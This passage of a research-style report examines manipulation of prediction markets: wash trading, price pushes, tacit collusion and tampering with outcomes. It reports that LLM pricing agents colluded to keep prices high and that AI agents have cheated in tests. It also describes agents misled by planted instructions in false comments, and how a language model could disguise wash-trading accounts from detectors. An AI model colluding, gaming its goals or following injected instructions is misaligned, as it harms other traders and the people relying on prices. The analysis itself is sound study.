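Laboratory evidence is mixed on whether prediction markets withstand manipulation. Hanson, Oprea and David Porter ran experimental markets with manipulators in 2006. According to Rhode and Strumpf's summary, the manipulators couldn't change how well prices predicted. *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, by Oprea, Porter and colleagues, describes an experiment in which outsiders forecast an asset's value from market prices alone. The prices significantly improved the outsiders' forecasts, although they reflected only part of what the traders knew. When some traders stood to gain from swaying those forecasts, they tried to move the price. In his blog post, Hanson counts the laboratory work as confirming the theory. But *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (2011), by Deck, Lin and Porter, presented laboratory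 evidence against the view that these markets withstand manipulation. Porter had worked on both of the earlier experiments.

Such experiments are also very different from Kalshi. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, note that the traders are typically undergraduates, the questions are abstract (such as the number of balls in an urn), and each study can run only a handful of markets.

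Rhode and Strumpf studied real election markets, including two crashes on TradeSports in 2004. The larger was on 15 October and the smaller on 13 September, when the price fell 13 points in 14 minutes. The effect was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero three minutes after the October selling stopped, and about 45 minutes after the September selling stopped. If the October seller had bought the contracts back immediately, they would have lost more than 10% of the money. The September seller could have made 4% at most.

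The data on the New York betting markets include 3,701 odds quotations from newspapers and 46 accusations of foul play. Nineteen of the accusations were of outright manipulation, and the rest were of wash bets or bluffs, which had no meaningful effect on the odds. After alleged Democratic manipulation in presidential races, the Democrat's price jumped by about 12 points over two days and then fell back sharply. When state and city races are included, the Democrat's price was still above its earlier range five days later. This evidence is weak, because a newspaper accusation isn't proof of manipulation, and real news may have moved the odds.

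Their best evidence comes from 11 sets of bets that one of the two placed during the 2000 presidential campaign on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money venue run by the University of Iowa. He used a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones share index to choose which party to back, so the bets carried no information about the race. They totaled $3,116, about 2% of all trading in those markets. On average, the price rose by 4% in the first half hour. Half of the rise was gone within two hours, and all of it within twelve.

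Some of the price changes lasted longer. Bets in the second half of the experiment moved prices by 8%, and the effect took a day to disappear, even though the market was larger by then. Rhode and Strumpf suggest that the newer traders were easier to fool. Bets placed on two linked contracts at once also took about a day to fade, perhaps because they looked more like bets by someone with inside knowledge. Eleven trades on a single, closely watched election can't rule out small lasting effects, and they are weak evidence about a contract that hardly anyone follows.

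### Pushes that lasted two months

Rasooly and Rozzi tested many more markets. They used Manifold, a site where users write most of the questions and trade in an internal currency. At the time, users could turn 100 units into a $1 charity donation. Between December 2023 and April 2024, the researchers randomly chose whether to push the price up five points, push it down five points, or do nothing in each of 817 markets. They skipped any market that would have cost more than 200 units ($2) to move. Every market had at least ten traders, and many of the questions were about AI.

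The bets opened a 10-point gap between the markets pushed up and those pushed down. If traders had fully corrected the prices, the gap would have closed, but it was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60. Most of the correction in the first month came in the first week.

| Markets, split by | Gap left after a week: higher half, or Yes | Gap left after a week: lower half, or No | p-value of the difference |
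|---|---|---|---|
| Trading in the last 24 hours | 4.9 points | 8.1 points | 0.041 |
| Same question also on Metaculus | 5.3 | 7.7 | 0.096 |
| Number of traders | 6.7 | 8.3 | 0.056 |
| Number of comments | 6.9 | 8.4 | 0.071 |
| Total trading volume | 6.9 | 8.1 | 0.191 |

Busier markets corrected more, as did markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, a forecasting site that gives traders a second estimate to check against. All five differences are in the same direction, but only the one for recent trading is statistically significant at the 5% level. Even among the markets with the most traders, a clear effect remained after a week.

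The effect also appeared with real money. For a few months, Manifold also ran markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars. Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the test on 110 of them, pushing prices by four points at an average cost of $15.72. Prices in the markets they pushed up stayed above those in the markets they pushed down on every day measured. The correction seemed faster than in the main experiment, but the sample was too small to be sure, and Manifold closed these markets before some of them had a full week of data.

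These results are hard to reconcile with the election studies unless the type of market matters a great deal. A presidential race has polls, constant news and thousands of people with a firm view of the odds. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, a market of 11 traders with widely spread beliefs reversed only about 40% of a price push, because each trader adjusted a limited bet and then stopped. The price was much harder to move when all the traders held the same belief, and traders who adopted the market price as their own belief corrected nothing. The size of the push may also matter, since a five-point move can look like a response to ordinary news, while a 44-point crash with no news gives traders a reason to bet against it.

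Manifold's design may also make pushes last longer than they would on Kalshi. An automated formula sets Manifold's prices, which change only when someone trades. On an exchange with an order book, such as Kalshi, market makers can cancel their quotes and post new ones nearer the old price without making a trade. However, Rasooly and Rozzi expect pushes to last longer on very large markets, though they didn't test this, because a push there costs more to undo and looks more like informed trading. When a contract on an AI model has only a few dozen traders, their experiment is probably a better guide than a presidential election market.

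### Fake volume on Polymarket

Sirolly and colleagues estimated that a quarter of trading on Polymarket, a crypto venue, was artificial. They analysed its complete trade records from November 2022 to October 2025, looking at who traded with whom because fast buying and selling alone doesn't distinguish artificial traders from honest market makers.

Their method first scores each wallet by how often it closes its positions before the contract settles. It then replaces each score with a weighted average of the wallet's starting score and the current scores of the wallets it trades with, and repeats this step until the scores stop changing. A market maker starts with a high score, but many of its customers buy and hold, which pulls its score down. Wash traders deal mostly with each other, so their scores stay high. The method counts trades between high-scoring wallets as likely wash trades.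 Unlike older methods, it doesn't need the contracts to return to the wallet where they started, so it can still detect the other wash trades if an outsider intercepts one.

By this measure, 14% of Polymarket's 1.26 million wallets took part in likely wash trading. Likely wash trades' share of total volume rose from July 2024 to a peak of almost 60% in December, fell below 5% by May 2025, and was back at about 20% in early October. Over the whole period, they made up 45% of volume in sports markets, 17% in election markets and 3% in crypto markets. In one week of March 2025, they reached 95% of election volume.

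These figures are estimates, since nobody has a list of confirmed wash trades to check them against. But shared display names and money transfers between wallets support them. Some clusters contained tens of thousands of wallets that traded almost entirely among themselves.

Most of this wash trading was probably not meant to move the odds. Polymarket charged no fees at the time and didn't verify users' identities, and many users expected it to issue a crypto token and give free tokens to people who had traded a lot. The fake trades could still mislead people, because Polymarket's home page ranked markets by their volume over the previous 24 hours, and wash traders could push a contract up the list. Yash Kanoria, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that wash trading adds neither liquidity nor information. It also tended to lose money, because outsiders sometimes took orders that the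 wash traders had meant for each other. Polymarket's newer taker fees make wash trading more expensive, but the data end before those fees were introduced.

### What AI agents change

None of these studies identifies an AI agent that manipulated a price, so claims about how agents will change the balance between manipulators and other traders are still conjecture.

Polymarket already had clusters of tens of thousands of wallets, which an ordinary script can run. A language model could make the accounts behave less alike by having each one hold some positions until the market resolves and trade with accounts outside the group. That would weaken any detector that looks for closed groups, but it would also expose the manipulator to losses against real traders, which wash traders try to avoid. US exchanges must verify their customers' identities, so extra accounts there require extra identities,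 which an AI model doesn't legitimately provide.

A bigger change is that a language model can write hundreds of different, plausible posts about company A's release date for very little money. Rasooly and Rozzi call shifting a price with comments instead of trades "manipulation through buzz", and they left it for later research. Nobody has measured how far such posts would move a price or for how long. On Manifold, markets with more comments recovered somewhat faster, but those comments probably reflected how many people were paying attention. Many fake comments would make a market look busy without adding anyone who might correct the price. AI trading agents that search the web before each trade might also treat the fake posts as evidence.

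Agents can also counter manipulation by watching thousands of contracts at once and betting against jumps that no news explains. Rhode and Strumpf found that prices recovered in days in the old New York markets, hours in Iowa and minutes on TradeSports, though those markets differed in much more than speed. But speed alone isn't enough. During Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment on Manifold, bots looking for mispriced contracts already did a large share of the trading, yet most of the price change the experiment caused persisted. To correct a price, a trader needs an independent estimate of the chance, which may be why prices recovered more on questions that also appeared on the forecasting site Metaculus. AI agents could supply such estimates cheaply for the many questions that no forecasting site covers.

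Even then, a small distortion may not be worth correcting. Suppose a manipulator lifts the quotes on company A by five cents, to a bid of 55 and an ask of 57, while an agent still estimates a 51% chance from its own research. Selling at the bid means buying No for 45 cents, or 46.7 with Kalshi's taker fee. If the agent trusts only its own research, it values the No contract at 49 cents and buys. If it gives equal weight to the market's 56-cent midpoint, it puts the chance at 53.5%, values the No contract at 46.5 cents, and does not trade. After a 20-cent push, an agent using equal weights would expect to make about 7.5 cents per contract after the fee.

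An agent that can post its own orders has more reason to trade against the five-cent push. It could offer Yes at 56 cents, pay the lower maker fee and expect to gain about 2 cents on each contract it sells. Small distortions are therefore most likely to last on contracts where few traders, human or automated, post quotes.

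## How prices form when many traders are AI agents

AI agents could make event-contract prices more accurate by making research cheaper. The gain will be smaller if the agents make the same mistakes, repeat the market price instead of checking it, or learn to compete less. Nobody has measured these effects on Kalshi or Polymarket. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents built on language models, notes that most evidence comes from simulated markets and that few studies observe agents trading together in a live one.

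### Why cheaper research should improve prices

Research takes time and money, so traders do it only if they expect to earn back the cost. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) models this choice. Anyone can pay a cost c to learn part of an asset's payoff, and the rest is unknowable. Traders who don't pay try to infer from the price what the informed traders know, but random changes in supply add noise, so the price reveals only part of it.

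As more traders pay for information, the price reveals more of it, so paying becomes less worthwhile. The market reaches equilibrium when informed and uninformed traders do equally well. That condition determines how informative the price is:

R² = 1 − (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

Here R² is the squared correlation between the price and the knowable part of the payoff, a is the traders' risk aversion, and n is the variance of the knowable part divided by the variance of the unknowable part. If n = 1 and ac = 0.1, R² is 0.78. Cutting the cost of research, c, to a tenth raises R² to 0.98. The amount of noise doesn't appear in the formula because extra noise attracts more informed traders, who exactly offset it.

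The same logic suggests that research by AI agents would help small contracts most. In the earlier example, nobody would spend $60 on research to make a $50 trading profit, but the trade becomes worthwhile if an AI agent can do the same research for $5.

Grossman and Stiglitz also show that without noise the model may have no equilibrium. If the price revealed everything, nobody would pay for research, and the price would then reveal nothing. They consider adding a security, similar to an event contract, that pays 1 if the asset's return is above average and 0 otherwise. Together, the two prices would reveal what the informed traders know, which would remove the reward for finding it out.

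The model also doesn't predict more liquidity. Once information is so cheap that everyone buys it, all traders hold the same beliefs and stop trading with each other. If every agent puts the chance of company A's release at 60%, none of them will sell Yes for less than 60 cents or buy it for more.

AI could still bring liquidity to small contracts by keeping quotes on thousands of them at little cost. But cheap research also helps the traders who accept those quotes. In the earlier market maker example, the break-even spread widened from 2 cents to 10 cents when the share of informed traders rose from 2% to 10%. An agent that posts quotes therefore has to keep up with the research of the agents that trade against it.

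### When agents make the same mistakes

Grossman and Stiglitz assume that the information traders buy is correct. Language models make errors, and averaging many forecasts removes those errors only to the extent that those errors differ. According to the review *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), the argument that a market can be efficient even when its traders are naive assumes that their errors are independent, which may not be true of agents running the same model.

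A standard formula shows how much shared errors matter. If n forecasts have errors of the same size and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. With ρ = 0.5, 1,000 agents are worth about two. However many agents join, the figure can't exceed 1/ρ.

| Correlation between errors | 3 forecasts are worth | 10 forecasts are worth | 1,000 forecasts are worth |
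|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

A market price isn't a simple average, since traders with more money count for more, but the same problem applies to it.

The correlation in the last row comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026). Spiro gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. For each question, each model saw the question and its background and gave one probability. The correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, and the average barely changed when Spiro excluded questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

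This measure overstates how far the models share avoidable mistakes. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1 and is the same for every model. Suppose two forecasters predict coin tosses, and each answers 50% plus or minus an independent slip of about 10 points. Their errors still have a correlation of 0.96, because neither could have known the result. Spiro contrasts the models' correlation of 0.77 with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but the comparison is fair only if the human studies measured errors in the same way.

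The three models also shared a bias that the formula leaves out. On average they overestimated the chance of a Yes by 7 to 14 percentage points, so averaging their forecasts wouldn't remove the bias. All three models are now old, and they worked without web search.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids the problem of the shared outcome by counting how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Two models agreed more often if they came from the same developer, had the same base architecture or were both more accurate. Better models may therefore make fewer but more similar mistakes.

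Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, found a similar pattern in trading decisions. They gave seven language models 64 invented market scenarios that varied the gap between an asset's price and its value, the recent trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. They then removed the part of each model's trading that the price gap explained and compared the remainders across models. Averaging over any number of such models could reduce the variance of this remainder only from 0.021 to 0.010, about the same reduction as averaging over two independent models.

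The correlation rose with the models' general ability, but sharing a provider made no clear difference, unlike in the multiple-choice study. The evidence on both points is weak because the seven models form only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them.

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for one asset, with language models trading alongside noise traders. The models received a signal of the asset's true value, which jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. The price stayed closer to that value as the share of traders that were language models increased. When all the traders were language models, the average gap between price and true value was between $1.33 and $2.10. These conditions favoured accurate prices, because the agents all had the same correct information.

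The result reversed when every agent also received eight false comments each round stating that the signal overstated the value by 25–30%. The gap between price and value grew with the share of language models and reached five to seven times the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were harmless. The false comments included an instruction to trade on the lower estimate, so the test partly measured how readily agents follow instructions. Traders on a real venue would also see different sources, and some would check them.

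Barton and colleagues report that 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents in their live memecoin market bought the same token within one hour. All of them ran the same language model. The average overlap between two agents' holdings also rose during the 21 days, from 0.30 to 0.47, where 1 means identical. But the agents had only 12 tokens to choose from and were reacting to the same market, so the shared model can't be the only cause.

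Human traders could add to the problem by asking the same models for advice. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' later forecasts, but the crowd's general movement towards the correct answer explained the shift. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, and Metaculus forecasters are probably less likely than most people to defer to a chatbot.

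### Agents that repeat the market price

An AI trading agent usually sees the current price before it makes its own estimate, as the models did in Prediction Arena, the real-money test by Zhang and colleagues. The agent might forecast close to that price, either because it treats the price as reliable or because the price anchors its estimate.

It is sensible for an agent to give the market price some weight, because the price may reflect information the agent lacks. But an agent that returns the price as its forecast adds no information and has no reason to accept anyone's quote. It can still add volume by posting a bid and an ask around the current price, or by trading on random variation in its own answers.

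Copying also slows the correction of mistakes. Suppose the price is 10 cents too high, each agent's own research gives the correct price, and each new price is a weighted average of the old price and that research. After three rounds, the error is 1.25 cents if agents give the old price half the weight, and 7.3 cents if they give it 90%.

The obvious test is to give a model the same questions with and without the market price, then compare how accurate its forecasts are and how close they are to that price. Neither Spiro nor Zhang and colleagues did this. Spiro's models never saw the crowd's forecast, while the agents in Prediction Arena always saw the market price.

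Spiro's results show that a good score could be misleading when a model can see the price. The best model had a Brier score of 0.161, while the Metaculus crowd, which could follow the news, scored 0.084 (lower is better). A model that copied the crowd would have cut its score by almost half without knowing anything more about the events. Zhang and colleagues therefore judge models by profit, because a model can make money only if it disagrees with the price and is right.

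By that standard, their agents showed little sign of adding information, because all six lost money on Kalshi. Trading costs may have hidden some useful knowledge, though. The researchers say the agents' positions were too small to move prices much. Their experiment therefore can't show what happens when thousands of similar agents read a price and trade on it.

### How trading programs can learn not to compete

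Traders who have the same information earn more as a group if each trades less than they would when competing. In the earlier example from Kyle's model, the price starts at 50 cents, the contract is worth 60, and every 100 contracts of net buying raises the price by half a cent. If two informed traders compete, each buys 667 contracts and earns about $22, and the price rises to 56.7 cents on average. As a cartel, they would each buy 500 contracts and earn $25, and the price would rise only to 55 cents. In tacit collusion, traders reach an outcome like this without agreeing or communicating.

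*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tested whether simple learning programs would collude. The simulated market had two informed traders, noise traders, a market maker, and investors who responded to the price but not to news. A new asset traded in each period and paid out at the end.

The informed traders were programs that were given the asset's value and chose their orders by Q-learning, a form of trial and error. Each program kept a table that scored every order size in every situation by how well it had paid. It usually chose the order size with the best score but sometimes tried another at random, less often over time. The programs had access to the last period's price and value but couldn't send each other messages.

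The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting. With little noise trading, average profits ended up about three-quarters of the way from the competitive level to the level of a perfect cartel, or roughly 10% above the competitive level. Both programs traded cautiously until the price moved further than usual. They then traded aggressively for about two periods, which cut profits for both, before becoming cautious again. When the researchers hid the last price from the programs, the extra profit disappeared.

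With heavy noise trading, the price no longer showed whether the other program had traded aggressively, yet profits stayed above the competitive level. The cause this time was a flaw in how the programs learned. If noise traders happen to push the price in the same direction as a large order, the order loses heavily, so the program gives it a low score and rarely tries it again. If a large order does well by chance, its score is too high, but the program keeps using it and the score comes down. As a result, the programs stopped placing large orders too readily. Under both mechanisms, more collusion meant lower liquidity and less informative prices.

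In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects to using the word "collusion" when there is no agreement, communication or intent. The objection is strongest for the learning flaw, because neither program responds to the other's actions. Dou and colleagues accept that some earlier researchers might not call this collusion, but it still makes prices less accurate.

The loss of accuracy could be fairly small. In the two-trader example, programs that captured three-quarters of the cartel's extra profit would each buy 583 contracts, taking the price to 55.8 cents instead of 56.7. Collusion generally weakened when the researchers increased the number of informed traders from two to nine. A small contract that only two or three agents research is therefore more exposed to collusion than one on a presidential election.

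These programs would also struggle to learn such behavior on a real venue. The simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. Polymarket's 15-minute crypto contracts fairly closely match the simulation's short-lived assets, and 20 million of them in a row would take about 570 years. Trading firms can train their programs in simulators first, but for the behavior to carry over, the programs would have to trade against similar ones in the live market. Every program in the main experiments used the same algorithm with the same settings. In a March 2025 version of the paper, Dou and colleagues argue that real traders could become similar by building on the same foundation models.

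Language models don't need this long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 periods. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and didn't suggest cooperating or mention that the rival was a computer.

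The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. One repeated the importance of profit, and the other noted that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level. With the first, prices were much higher and total profits were close to those of a monopoly. When the researchers replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent set higher prices, so concern about price wars was at least part of the cause. The main result also held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

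Trading event contracts differs from selling products because anyone can undercut a wide spread by posting a better quote. The nearest equivalent would be two market-making agents that both keep a four-cent spread on a contract nobody else quotes. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes an experiment closer to event contract trading, in which language models traded in a simulated auction with both buyers and sellers. Sellers colluded much more when they could message each other, and less under regulatory oversight.

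Prices above the competitive level don't prove collusion, though. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports similar auctions in which language models did not fully converge on the competitive price, and their prices varied more than those in human experiments. If agents miss the competitive price even without colluding, researchers need to measure how far they miss it before attributing the gap to collusion. Reading the agents' written reasoning won't establish whether they colluded either. In one study in the survey, the model whose reasoning most closely matched its actions still kept prices above the competitive level.

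### When similar agents stop quoting together

Shared errors can also reduce liquidity. Suppose five agents post quotes on the company A contract, and each withdraws its quotes 10% of the time. If they withdraw independently, all five are absent at once for about five minutes a year. If they run the same model on the same news and withdraw together, all five are absent for more than 36 days a year.

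The price can then jump without any new evidence. In the earlier order book, sellers offered 1,000 Yes contracts at 52 to 55 cents. If agents had posted all of those offers and cancelled them together, the best remaining offer might be one person's at 70 cents. A purchase of a single contract would then move the last traded price to 70 cents, and other agents might treat that as news. People who hold the contract would also find it harder to sell at a fair price.

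A market maker may reasonably withdraw when news breaks, because informed traders may know more about it. But that is also when people most want the market's forecast. Readers can partly guard against an unreliable price by checking the spread and the number of contracts on offer as well as the last price.

Event contracts have some protection from the spiral of forced selling that can follow a loss of liquidity in other markets. When both sides have paid in full, a price move can't trigger a demand for more money. By contrast, in the leveraged crypto accounts that Barton and colleagues studied, forced closures made up 3.2% of closed positions and 74% of gross losses.

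The same researchers also counted 3,878 "sell cascades" in their memecoin market, each with at least ten agents selling within ten minutes. These cascades don't necessarily indicate a mass exit, because the agents took about 300,000 actions in 21 days, or roughly 100 every ten minutes, so ten sellers in that time was not unusual. About 93% of trades took place in five-minute periods with both buying and selling, so agents running one model can evidently still take opposite sides when their owners give them different settings and strategies. However, these agents traded against pools of tokens and didn't post quotes that they could cancel, so their behavior is weak evidence of whether market-making agents would withdraw together.

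## Outcome manipulation: changing the event that was bet on

Outcome manipulation means acting to change the event that a contract pays on. A price manipulator has to sell before other traders correct the price, but an outcome manipulator who succeeds can hold the contract until it pays out. People have influenced outcomes, or apparently tried to, by reciting certain words, threatening a journalist and tampering with a weather sensor. In the largest measured case, a small group of accounts made about $8 million in two months from Bitcoin contracts. None of these cases has a confirmed link to an AI agent, although AI agents have cheated to reach their goals in tests unrelated to betting.

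### When changing the event pays

Suppose a trader holds q Yes contracts and can raise the probability of the event by δ at a cost of c. Each contract pays $1, so the action adds qδ to the expected payout. It is worth taking if

qδ > c.

With 50,000 contracts and δ = 0.2, any action that costs less than $10,000 is profitable on average. The price the trader paid for the contracts doesn't matter, because that money is already spent. Holders of No contracts have the same incentive to make the event less likely, which is often easier than making it more likely. One engineer might be able to delay company A's release past 31 March, but could rarely bring it forward alone.

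The cost c includes the risk of punishment. A 10% chance of a $50,000 fine adds $5,000 to it.

A trader who doesn't yet hold any contracts has to buy them first, which raises the price. In Kyle's model, this trader is in the same position as the insider. Both know that the contract is worth more than the market thinks, in this case because the trader is about to make it so. If each contract bought raises the price by λ, the trader makes q(δ − λq) before paying for the action. The best order is q = δ/2λ, which makes

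δ² / 4λ.

At that point, the higher purchase price offsets half of the qδ that the trader's influence adds. The table shows how much a trader could spend on the action and still break even. The first column of results uses the earlier example, in which every 100 contracts of net buying raise the price by half a cent.

| Rise in the event's chance | Earlier example | Market 10 times as deep | Market 100 times as deep |
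|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | $12.50 | $125 | $1,250 |
| 20 points | $200 | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| 50 points | $1,250 | $12,500 | $125,000 |

These figures assume that market makers don't suspect manipulation. Doubling the trader's influence quadruples the profit, while doubling the market's depth only doubles it. A thin market therefore offers some protection, since a $200 profit won't pay for much help in changing the outcome. But it offers little protection when changing the outcome costs nothing.

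Contracts on one person's words or one small decision are the most exposed for this reason. That person can often decide the outcome alone, with almost no effort or expense. Presidential election markets are far deeper, but one person's actions hardly change the odds. Raising a candidate's chance by a hundredth of a percentage point adds only $100 to the value of a million contracts. The CFTC has warned exchanges about contracts on whether someone will say certain words, interact with someone or attend an event, according to Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks*.

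### Words, threats and a weather sensor

In October 2025, traders on Kalshi and Polymarket were betting on which words speakers would use in the quarterly earnings call of Coinbase, a crypto exchange. Craig reports that the company's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, told listeners at the end of the call that he had been tracking the market. He then recited "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) puts the total bet at $84,000. The recital took seconds, so even a very small position would have made it worthwhile.

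Some people bet on their own actions. Kalshi permanently banned the former US congressman George Santos over his bets on whether he would attend the State of the Union address, according to AP's *Kalshi bans ex-Congressman George Santos for life, alleging insider trading* (2026). Kalshi alleged insider trading, but a person who bets on their own attendance can also decide the result by attending or staying away.

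Traders can also pressure someone who does not want to be involved in the bet. On 10 March 2026, an Iranian missile hit open ground near the Israeli city of Beit Shemesh, and Emanuel Fabian of the *Times of Israel* reported the impact. In his own account, *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket*, Fabian (2026) says that traders had bet more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. Intercepted missiles did not count, so people holding No contracts wanted him to write that Israel had intercepted this one.

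Over several days, they went from sending polite emails to forging a message in which Fabian appeared to agree to the correction. One bettor offered another journalist a share of the winnings for persuading him. Someone then threatened Fabian's life and described his family, complaining that he was about to cost the group $900,000. The Washington Post's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026) quotes one of the messages, which the newspaper reviewed. Fabian went to the police and did not change the report. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved.

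If the $900,000 figure was true, the group held at least 900,000 "No" contracts, since each costs at most $1. Raising their chance of winning by five percentage points would have been worth at least $45,000. The missile had already landed, so they were trying to change the evidence used to settle the market, not the strike itself.

In Paris, someone seems to have tampered with the sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport that Polymarket used to settle contracts on the city's highest daily temperature. On the evenings of 6 and 15 April 2026, the recorded temperature jumped and quickly fell back. According to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026), one trader had bet $119 that the temperature on 15 April would pass the equivalent of 64°F, and made a $21,398 profit. The contracts had therefore cost little more than half a cent each. The bet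 was 20 times the trader's typical stake. No other weather station in the area recorded the jump.

Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the French weather service, Météo-France, inspected the station and then filed a complaint with the airport police. Météo-France told DL News that the complaint rested on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" and on the sensor data. This is good evidence of tampering, but it doesn't establish who did it. Suggestions that someone used a hair dryer or a lighter came from people online.

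The Paris contract paid on a sensor reading, which someone can change without changing the weather. Gil (2026), in *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co*, makes the point that Kalshi's weather markets might seem safe because nobody controls the weather. Those markets were on course for $1.1 billion in annual volume. If the Paris contract had paid on the median of three sensors, a manipulator would have needed to tamper with two. Polymarket switched to a device at Paris–Le Bourget Airport, but a manipulator would still need to reach only one device.

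Other physical events, such as wildfires, are easy to cause. *People are making wildfire bets on prediction markets* (Paddison, 2026) reports experts' warnings that such bets could lead to disaster. Starting a fire costs almost nothing, so the main deterrents are conscience and the criminal penalty.

### Pushing Bitcoin in the last ten seconds

The best statistical evidence of outcome manipulation comes from contracts on the price of Bitcoin. On 12 February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that paid $1 if Bitcoin was higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. It settled on the price at a single moment, taken from a data feed that averages several large exchanges. Someone holding Yes could therefore buy Bitcoin just before the window ended to try to push the price above its starting level.

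Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, looked for such pushes on Binance, the largest crypto exchange. In the typical window, traders exchanged about 105,000 contracts on Polymarket and $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance. Even so, after the launch, net order flow on Binance in the last ten seconds of each window rose by about 50%. The increase was 3.9 times as large in windows where the contract was close to 50 cents, when a push is most likely to decide the result. In those windows, about a quarter of the price movement reversed within ten seconds, whereas real news would have had a more lasting effect.

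The researchers then selected the 10% of windows with the most unusual order flow at the end, about 1,600. These fell disproportionately overnight and at weekends, when moving the Bitcoin price takes less money. A side with a 90–100% chance shortly before the close lost 1% of the time in ordinary windows, but 34% of the time when large late orders went against it. This comparison probably overstates the effect of manipulation, because large orders against the favourite make an upset more likely whatever the reason for them.

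Dai and colleagues give two reasons to doubt the innocent explanation that market makers were trading Bitcoin to hedge their contracts. When a contract is nearly certain to pay, its value hardly changes with small moves in the Bitcoin price, so there is little to hedge. Market makers would also normally build up a hedge throughout the window instead of in one burst at the end.

Of about 243,000 wallets, 821 made $8.2 million in the suspect windows and broke even in the rest. Retail traders lost $7.6 million in the same windows. The researchers identified the manipulators by their profits, so some of the 821 may have been lucky. The records also don't show whether any of them were AI agents.

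In August 2026, Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, and soon set the averaging window to the final 60 seconds. A push in the last ten seconds then moved the settlement price only a sixth as much, and the signs of manipulation largely disappeared. A group of 921 wallets that had made $7.4 million in suspect windows over the 79 days before the change made $8,000 in the 79 days after it. Wallets chosen for their past winnings would tend to do worse later anyway, but the unusual order flow on Binance, a measure that doesn't depend on who made money, also faded.

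A longer contract gave similar protection. Polymarket's 15-minute Bitcoin contract used the same settlement rule, but late order flow rose by only about 7% and had no detectable effect on the price. Both designs reduce δ for a given amount spent.

In Dai and colleagues' model, other Bitcoin traders can't tell a late attempt to move the price from an informed order, so the price of Bitcoin itself becomes less informative. Hanson and Oprea's earlier result that a manipulator can make prices more accurate therefore doesn't apply to this case.

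### When both sides push

Each outcome benefits someone, so opposing manipulators' efforts might cancel out. *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) models this possibility in a market inside a company, where employees bet on whether a project will finish on time and can also help or hinder it.

Each trader chooses a position and a push, which shifts the log-odds of success, ln(π / (1 − π)), up or down. Larger pushes cost increasingly more. The traders are risk averse and disagree about the odds even after learning everything that the price reveals. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that traders who hold more Yes than No push towards success, and that traders who hold more No push against it. Their condition for how hard each trader pushes simplifies to

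marginal cost of the push = (πᵢ − p) / Aᵢ,

where πᵢ is trader i's final estimate of the chance, p is the price and Aᵢ is the trader's risk aversion.

Suppose two equally risk-averse traders end up with estimates of 50% and 10% for the project's chance of success. The price is then 25 cents, the midpoint in log-odds, which is 25 points below the optimist's estimate and 15 points above the pessimist's. If the marginal cost of effort rises in proportion to the effort, the optimist puts five units into helping the project succeed for every three that the pessimist puts into making it fail. Of those eight units, six cancel out and two raise the project's chance of success.

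With two such traders, the net effect of their pushes always favours the less likely outcome, though never enough to take the price past 50 cents. The price still reflects all the traders' information, including how they pushed. The company gets a useful forecast, but the market has changed the project it was meant to forecast, and employees have wasted effort working against each other.

This partial cancelling requires that both sides can affect the event, and on a public exchange often only one side can. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) models a setting in which some people with influence may not trade. It gives the example of a congressional staffer who knows how a vote is likely to go and can also sway it. If the staffer holds Yes contracts and nobody holding No contracts can sway the legislators, nothing offsets the staffer's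 influence.

### Rewards that don't invite sabotage

A company could avoid the problem by paying for forecasts in a way that never rewards harm. It might start with a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, under which forecasters maximize their expected reward by reporting what they believe.

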